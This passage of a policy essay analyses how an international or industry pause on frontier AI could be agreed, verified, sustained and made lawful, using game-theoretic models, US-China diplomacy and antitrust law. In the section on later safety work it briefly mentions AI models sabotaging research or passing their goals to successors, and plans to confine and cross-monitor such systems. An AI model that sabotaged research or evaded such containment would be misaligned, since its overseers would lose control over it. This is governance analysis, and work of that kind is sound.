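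But Amodei wants the chip restrictions to preserve the American lead. Those restrictions give a Chinese developer no reason to pause, because it could not buy the chips even if it did. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans, by contrast, gave countries a reason to join because those that joined could trade again.

Offering chips as a reward would make joining more attractive but cheating easier. Gan calculates that a developer six months behind the leader, with the same amount of compute, would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. Renting computing power to developers would be safer than selling them chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that resumes forbidden work, but the customer would have to trust a foreign company not to cut it off for other reasons.

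Governments could reserve public contracts, or their whole market, for developers that had joined the agreement. This would put pressure on a company that depends on foreign customers, much less on one with a large home market, and very little on one that gives its models away. For a new entrant inside a participating country, an ordinary law would be simpler. Data centres could refuse to host very large training runs for any developer that had not accepted the pause.

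The countries that make chips and the companies that rent them out would have to act together to keep chips and computing power from an outsider abroad, since one willing seller could undo the others' work. They would have to accept lost sales, say exactly what the outsider must do to regain access, and act before the outsider could make good enough chips of its own. They should also expect retaliation. Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

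### Two states that might both prefer to stop

An outsider would need less persuading if it preferred a pause for its own sake. Roussel, Lauwaert and their colleagues ask when this would be true of two rival states. Each state's choice in Roussel and colleagues' model depends on four things:

- The capability gap combines computing power, research progress and national income. It determines who is more likely to win if both make the same choice.
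- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control falls on both states, whoever causes the disaster. The model measures it against the value of a safe win, and it can be many times larger.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and which state could build it.

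These factors determine whether the states both pause, both race, or end up in the stag hunt or the "Subversion" described earlier. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

In their model, Roussel and colleagues set the risk of disaster at 15% for a state that races and wins. They cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. They also assume that no third developer exists to spoil the moratorium. Even so, they think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, though growing.

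In the model, promising the loser a share of the benefits reduces the winner's advantage, which lowers the level of fear at which both states would accept a pause. Such a promise could therefore serve as a reward other than chips. It would resemble the fund that drew developing countries into the Montreal Protocol, but the leader would have to keep the promise after winning.

### Would Chinese developers join?

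China's government could order its developers to pause, so the decision would rest mainly with Beijing. If American developers paused whatever China did, China would do better to continue, unless it greatly feared a disaster. If they paused only on condition that China did too, China could no longer catch up while they stood still. It would have to choose between pausing, which would keep it a few months behind, and racing against a country with more compute, whose AI systems were increasingly building their own successors. China might then see a pause as a good way to avoid falling further behind.

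Chinese officials have also said they take the risks seriously. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to address the security dangers of AI and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage such risks.

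The American and Chinese governments made modest arrangements in 2026, none of which limits what either country may train. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after Shenzhen that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans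 involved in military decisions that use AI.

The Chinese government reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to contain China. This is a partly fair description of Amodei's plan, because the plan asks China to cooperate while denying it chips. A pause on those terms would keep China in second place and offer it only safety in return.

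China also has reason to doubt that the United States would join. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations again. In September, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its advantage over China.

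China therefore looks unlikely to agree to a pause in the near future, but it could plausibly agree to something smaller. In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common tests before release could later serve as a shared tripwire.

Open-weight models would be hard to agree on even in friendlier negotiations, because Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. A pause that banned all new open releases would require China to give up part of its foreign policy as well as its research. The two sides might agree to let developers keep publishing models up to a certain capability and hold back anything stronger. Models they had already published would remain available to developers who had not signed the agreement.

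## How long a pause can last and how it ends

Even if every developer joins a pause and complies, the pause can become harder to sustain over time. Chipmakers keep producing chips while developers hold off on training more capable models, so a developer that broke the agreement in the third year could advance faster than one that broke it in the first.

### The agreement clock

Gan works out this effect for a leading country and a follower six months behind it, both of which have paused. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it complies for 24 months and then resumes, it needs only 5.74 months to close the same capability gap. The leader's response window is this catch-up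 time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

At each review date, both governments decide whether to continue the pause. Gan assumes that each values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. A country that advances alone gets all of that control and its rival gets none. Otherwise, each expects half. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A shared pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and the other payoffs follow in the same way:

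| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate at which it would expose a secret programme, in findings per month. Each country pays 27m for it. Two conditions must hold:

- **Deterrence.** A cheater caught in time falls back to the race payoff of 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from pausing if the chance of being caught within the window is at least 32%. For a window of w months, this requires m to be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w.
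- **Participation.** A shared pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
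|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing, after 18.9 months. From then on the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring, even though neither has cheated.

Even before that date, monitoring deters only a government that weighs the odds as governments do in the model. A government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would buy.

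### What moves the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the changes in the date are more informative than the date itself.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
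| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. A cheating follower would need 4.2 months to catch up, so after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before it could do so, and the game no longer applies. In Gan's model, matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and reduces the shortest workable window to 5.44 months.

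The example treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which may be too pessimistic for the leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for all 36 months, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts because it has much more compute. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

The leader must also be willing to restart when it discovers a breach. Gan's simulation puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the pause can then be sustained only until month 10.4. Greater danger makes a shared pause more valuable, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce by threatening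 to restart.

Chip growth is the assumption an agreement could most directly change. If the countries capped their chip stocks and research capacity stopped growing, the response window would not shrink. But researchers could still find ways to get more from the same chips, so a cap would probably only make the window shrink more slowly.

### Who decides that it is over

A pause can end on a fixed date, after a vote, when developers pass a safety test, or in stages.

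If a pause has a fixed term, nobody has to decide whether the conditions for ending it have been met. Developers can also set the first review well before they expect the response window to become too short, and renew the pause if the checks are still good enough. A pause with a short term can last longer through renewal, as when influenza researchers extended a 60-day moratorium in 2012. But each renewal gives every member a chance to leave.

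How long a pause lasts depends heavily on whether it continues or ends when developers disagree. Suppose seven developers vote on whether to continue the pause, and each independently has an 80% chance of voting yes. If renewal must be unanimous, the pause has a 21% chance of continuing after each vote. If renewal needs only a simple majority, the chance is 97%. If the pause instead continues until all seven vote to end it, the chance that it ends at any one vote is about 1 in 78,000.

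If developers vote on when to end a pause, no central authority can make the losing side obey. If five developers vote to continue the pause and two want to resume development, the pause holds only if those two would rather stay in it than race against the other five. Majority voting is therefore most useful for choosing a restart date when all the developers mainly want to restart together. Requiring unanimity to end the pause may only drive a frustrated member to defect.

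A pause can be set to end when developers pass a safety test, which ties its end to the reason for pausing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it, perhaps at 1% existential risk per month. This rewards developers for finding safer methods instead of just making them wait. But the companies would put heavy pressure on the assessors, and bias would be hard to prove. The cap is also high, as the group acknowledges. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months.

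Rivals would also have to agree on who may resume when one developer passes the test. If only that developer may resume, everyone has a reason to do safety research, but the others may abandon the pause. If everyone may resume, careless developers benefit from a careful one's work. The developer that passed could instead publish its safety methods and wait a short, fixed period before resuming, while the others try to meet the same standard.

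Resuming development in stages limits how much any developer can gain at each step. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. In a later stage, they might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors could find faults in their checks while the permitted work was still limited. Developers would need to agree on how to move back a stage as well as forward, since otherwise their only options after a failed check would be to carry on or stop everything.

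### The race to restart

Developers that expect a common restart date have good reason to prepare for it by buying chips, collecting data and designing the next model without training it. The AI Futures Project warns that they might also use existing models to generate training data in advance, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff when an agreement dissolves. The Soviet Union similarly used a halt in nuclear testing to prepare for its burst of tests in 1961.

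Gan's formulas show how much difference the chips alone could make. If a developer pauses at the start of the 18-month period that ends with AI outperforming human scientists, it covers the same ground more quickly afterwards:

| Length of pause (months) | Time needed after restart (months) | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

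A three-year pause would delay the end of the period by less than two years and squeeze the most dangerous development into under four months. Safety researchers would enter those months knowing more but have much less time to react to surprises. Ideas and data stored up during the pause could make the jump afterward even bigger.

Developers could limit the jump by restarting with no more compute than they used for training before the pause, then raising the limit in small steps. Publishing research during the pause would stop any developer from building up a private stock of ideas, although it would also help outsiders. Capping chip production would tackle the problem earlier, but chipmakers and their governments would have to agree.

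### Cheating before a known end date

A fixed end date also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each developer gets a monthly payoff of 6 if both pause and 5 if both race, while a developer that cheats as its rival pauses gets 7. Cheating in the final month therefore gains a developer 1, and its rival has no later month of the pause in which to punish it. If both expect cheating in the final month, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first, so in theory the pause never starts. Economists call this the last-period problem.

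In a stag hunt, a developer loses by breaking the pause while its rival keeps to it, even in the final month, so the pause need not unravel. It might not unravel in a prisoner's dilemma either, because real developers might not reason all the way back from the last month to the first. But if a breach takes six months to detect, they will notice that nobody can punish a breach committed in the last six months.

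A pause is easier to sustain when its end date is uncertain. If the pause has a 10% chance of ending each month, whatever the developers do, cheating loses money on average as long as the rival finds out within six months. If the chance is 5%, the rival has 13 months to find out. Ending the pause when a developer passes a safety test can provide some of this uncertainty, but only until everyone can see that a developer is about to pass.

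Penalties that outlast the pause are probably more practical. For a year after the restart, developers could leave their deposits in place and let inspectors examine old training records. A developer found to have cheated in the final months of the pause would have to stop while the others continued, and it would lose its deposit even if it refused.

A known end date also has an advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating less than about four months before the restart cannot overtake the paused leader in time. It would still have a half-finished model when development restarts, so late cheating may be more common than cheating in the middle of the pause, though less dangerous.

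### A wait between one model and the next

Under Amodei's proposal, each new model would have its own short waiting period, so developers would not need a common restart date. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants to rule out full recursive self-improvement while still allowing the many routine ways AI already helps researchers.

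The wait delays research only slightly if AI contributes little to it. If a new model would make research 10% faster, researchers who spend 60 days with the old model instead lose about five days of progress. If the new model would make them three times as fast, they lose 40 days, and the loss approaches the full 60 as the speed-up grows. Someone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate research therefore has little reason to object to such a rule.

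Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that safety and security researchers may use the new model immediately, and that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Häggström calculates that if unstoppable AI is six model generations away, waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should abandon the race whatever its rivals do.

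The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer lag of perhaps nine months between the end of a model's training and its use in AI research. The lag would also delay any chance for the model to sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public might get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, which would give society more time to adapt.

Because the waits start and end at different times, developers don't all stockpile chips for the same date. Each new model also brings a new wait, so no wait is the last. But a developer could split a big improvement into many small ones, none of which counts as "significant". Auditors would also have to distinguish forbidden AI research from permitted safety work. In Gan's simulations, a lag that binds only the leader makes the world more dangerous when a follower keeps racing.

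Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and BNN Bloomberg reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The delay combines a fixed term with a safety test, but Anthropic set the test and will judge the result.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer slowdown, called Plan A, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would reach an agreement in 2029, then set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate. They would pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

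Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains why the pause should not last forever. Agreements between rivals tend to break down; the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimate that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let anyone with university-grade hardware train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such machine.

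A five-year pause is about three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The comparison is not quite fair, because Plan A would send new chips only to registered data centres that both countries could inspect, so a secret programme could not use them to catch up faster. But a government could openly seize the data centres on its own soil and leave the agreement with far more compute than it had at the start. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips if the agreement failed. That would reduce the advantage of leaving first, but a false alarm could destroy a large part of both economies.

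Plan A has no firm end date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the countries would first become very confident that their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably had the goals people intended. The countries would then give these systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, partly to prevent people from breaking the agreement. If the systems advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, the countries should wait. The AI systems would therefore become the enforcer that the agreement lacked, but only after the countries had solved alignment, which the pause was meant to give them time to do.

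### Work that would justify the cost

In Gan's simulations, most of the benefit of a pause comes from safety research, not from the delay. The leader's year-long pause described earlier cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the leader did no safety research during the pause and used all its compute to serve customers, that chance would still be 71%.

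Longer pauses bring diminishing returns. When both countries pause and do safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. The second year lowers the chance by 20 percentage points and the fourth by less than one, though the loss from delaying medicines and other benefits is roughly the same each year. If the follower remains dangerous until it also finishes its safety research, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 7%, and the countries would gain far more from sharing safety methods.

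All of these results depend on the assumption that a year of ordinary safety research makes every later model about 64% less dangerous. If lessons from today's models do not apply to much more capable ones, a pause mostly delays the danger. This is the main argument for pausing late, as Plan A proposes, when AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Those systems would also be more dangerous to keep running, so the plan would confine them to data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and would have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

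Better verification should come early because it can lengthen the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months in Gan's example. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology Plan A needs would take one or two years to prepare. Security work is also relatively safe to do during a pause, since protecting a model from theft does not make it more capable. Anthropic has restricted access to the computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Parekh reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow.

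Safety research that could also improve a model's capabilities is harder to manage. The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish it by default, so a developer that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would have to share the results with its competitors. But developers may avoid testing safety methods on their best models if publishing the results would reveal how they built them. The group would therefore start by allowing 5% of compute for this research, a share small enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capability work, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were producing useful safety research.

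## Antitrust law and the charge of collusion

In the United States, rival developers who agreed on any of these terms might violate antitrust law, because an agreement to stop developing products resembles a cartel's agreement to limit production.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Two carmakers that develop an engine together, for example, can argue that buyers will get a better car sooner. But some kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants may not argue that it was justified. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully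 Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule if an arrangement is unfamiliar, or if the industry could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI developers can build models without one another's help, so they would have to argue that a pause is an unfamiliar arrangement.

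### Why safety may not be a defence

A pause could fail under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify their ban by claiming it was dangerous.

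Developers who paused because racing was too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. But a bridge collapse also mostly harms people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the harm is a clearer difference, but developers could not be sure that a court would depart from the 1978 decision because of it.

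The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Sherman Act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so if a pause cost subscribers $100 million, the developers might have to pay $300 million. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter a company's lawyers even if the company would probably win.

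### How the design changes the risk

A developer that decides by itself to pause runs little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Its rivals may follow its example if each decides independently. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this distinction to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could stop competing with a careful rival without anyone's consent, but it also promised to help that rival, which would presumably require the rival's agreement. A court might consider that agreement an illegal limit on output.

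The shared auditor model in Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme is easier to defend than a contract among rivals. Each developer would sign only with the auditor, and could argue that an independent body was applying an objective test. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single arrangement among competitors. A participation threshold would make that finding more likely, because each contract would take effect only if enough rivals signed one too.

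A formal agreement among the developers carries the greatest risk. Felstead points out that the terms that would make it credible would also help a plaintiff to prove that it existed:

| What makes a pause credible | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
|---|---|
| A common text that takes effect when enough developers sign | Each developer agreed because the others did |
| A duty to tell rivals about a failed test | Competitors shared information about unreleased products |
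| Inspections and chip counts | Competitors checked that everyone kept to the limits |
| Deposits and penalties | Competitors considered the limits binding |

A well-designed pause would look much like a cartel, because both need ways to detect and punish cheating. A pause is legally safest if each developer stops without consulting the others, but then no developer has much assurance that its rivals will stop too.

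### A lawsuit over public statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement much less formal than a signed contract. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

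*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. It also cites Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

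The plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that executives who endorsed a general direction, and left the details for later, had agreed to anything specific. Lehane's statement probably helps their case more, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace of development. A more precise conditional promise would be easier to attack. If a developer publicly offered to pause on a certain date provided a named rival did too, and the rival publicly accepted, a court could easily find an agreement.

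### Ways to make a pause lawful

Developers could try to reduce the legal risk in several ways, which differ mainly in whom they would protect the developers from.

| Route | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from states and private plaintiffs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that requires the pause | Full | Full | Congress would have to pass it |
| An exemption for safety agreements | Substantial | Substantial, if developers can prove that it applies | Congress would have to pass it |
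| Agency guidelines | Some | None | The agencies can change them |
| A letter about a specific plan | Some | None | It may take months |
| Separate announcements | Not needed if the decisions are independent | Not needed if the decisions are independent | Rivals may not follow |

A legal duty to pause would be the cleanest solution, because developers that stopped on the government's orders would not be conspiring. Felstead considers it the least likely option in the near term. A House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could help verify a pause but would not force developers to stop.

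A 1993 law gives some protection to joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a joint venture can limit damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He proposes an amendment to cover pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

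### The bill to exempt safety agreements

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Senate's Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI in order to reduce certain risks. These include help with biological weapons, the loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes substantially more likely. The exemption has several conditions:

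- The companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before the pause, describing the risk and the planned restriction. They do not need its approval.
- Reducing the risk must be their exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part".
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.
- A court can still stop the pause if the Justice Department shows that it is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

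The second condition could be a problem for the leading developer, since a pause that reduced the danger might also protect its market share. A plaintiff would argue that protecting market share was a substantial part of the developer's purpose. The last condition could be a problem for a pause that covered only American developers. Dangerous AI development by China is one of the listed risks, so the government could argue that the pause would make things worse by letting Chinese developers catch up.

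Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors advised the bill's sponsors on it, argues that only legislation would give companies enough certainty. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed an exemption. AI developers seem similarly cautious. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter attempts to copy their models. Companies that want an exemption have an interest in describing the law as a serious obstacle, but their caution about such a modest form of cooperation suggests that they would be very reluctant to agree to a pause.

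### Guidelines and review letters

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on an update in July. By early August they had issued no guidance on AI security.

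Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough. They presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A pause works only if there are no such efforts at the frontier.

Commenters disagreed about how much the new guidelines should allow. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect joint AI testing and the sharing of information about misuse, but its submission, *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), argues that sharing plans for future output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". Developers could hardly agree on a pause without sharing such plans.

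Developers could instead describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter would describe only the department's present intentions. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation.

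Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidelines or review letters could help. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that the agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition.

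### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on technical development as an example. Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition. AI developers might argue that a pause leads to safer progress, but they would have to prove it.

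In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers who agreed to a pause would also be holding back technology, but they would be doing it to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement denied the public cleaner air. Regulators may still be hard to persuade. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, and that a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

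### Whether developers need to wait

Altman does not think companies need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working together on safety. The lawyer Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing accident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

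Altman is therefore probably right about much of the preparation for a pause. Each developer can admit evaluators, improve its monitoring and publish its own conditions for stopping. But Altman was talking about beginning work to give people confidence in AI safety, which is less legally risky than agreeing on when to stop. The data that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to share on how fast their models improve may bring them closer to collusion, especially if they use it to set a common speed.

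### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

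Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation, even if its leaders have good intentions.

A pause could protect the leading developers even if none of them intended it to. They would keep earning money from their existing models, while a newcomer might be unable to train the better model it needed to win customers. Audits would also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, and a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

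One reply is that the leaders could just as easily lose their position during a pause. If it applied only to models beyond today's frontier, newcomers could still catch up, and the cost of doing so would fall every year. But the pause would eventually have to stop the newcomers too, or they would overtake the leaders. An agreement that restrains outsiders more effectively therefore also gives more protection to the companies already ahead.

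Just Security argues that the Senate bill would also help smaller developers, because they can't afford lengthy legal reviews and no startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. This is a good reason to let smaller developers share information about threats, but larger companies might still decide when everyone must stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI would not need a waiver to take up Sacks's dare to pace themselves, since a company can lawfully slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run by six weeks. But its rivals could carry on. Congress could pass a law that binds all American developers and set the terms itself, though the companies would certainly lobby over it.

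If Congress chose an exemption instead, it could reduce the advantage a pause gives the leading developers by setting an expiry date for each pause and giving smaller developers a chance to object. Under the Senate bill, the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a newcomer might not learn what its larger rivals had agreed until the pause had begun. The department could publish a summary of each notice without revealing technical secrets, but only if Congress amended the bill.

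## Ceasefires between armies

Congress could bind American developers by law, but no legislature has authority over two armies at war. Armies still agree to stop fighting, often while each suspects the other will use the time to rearm. Combatants declared more than 2,000 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, according to *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021).

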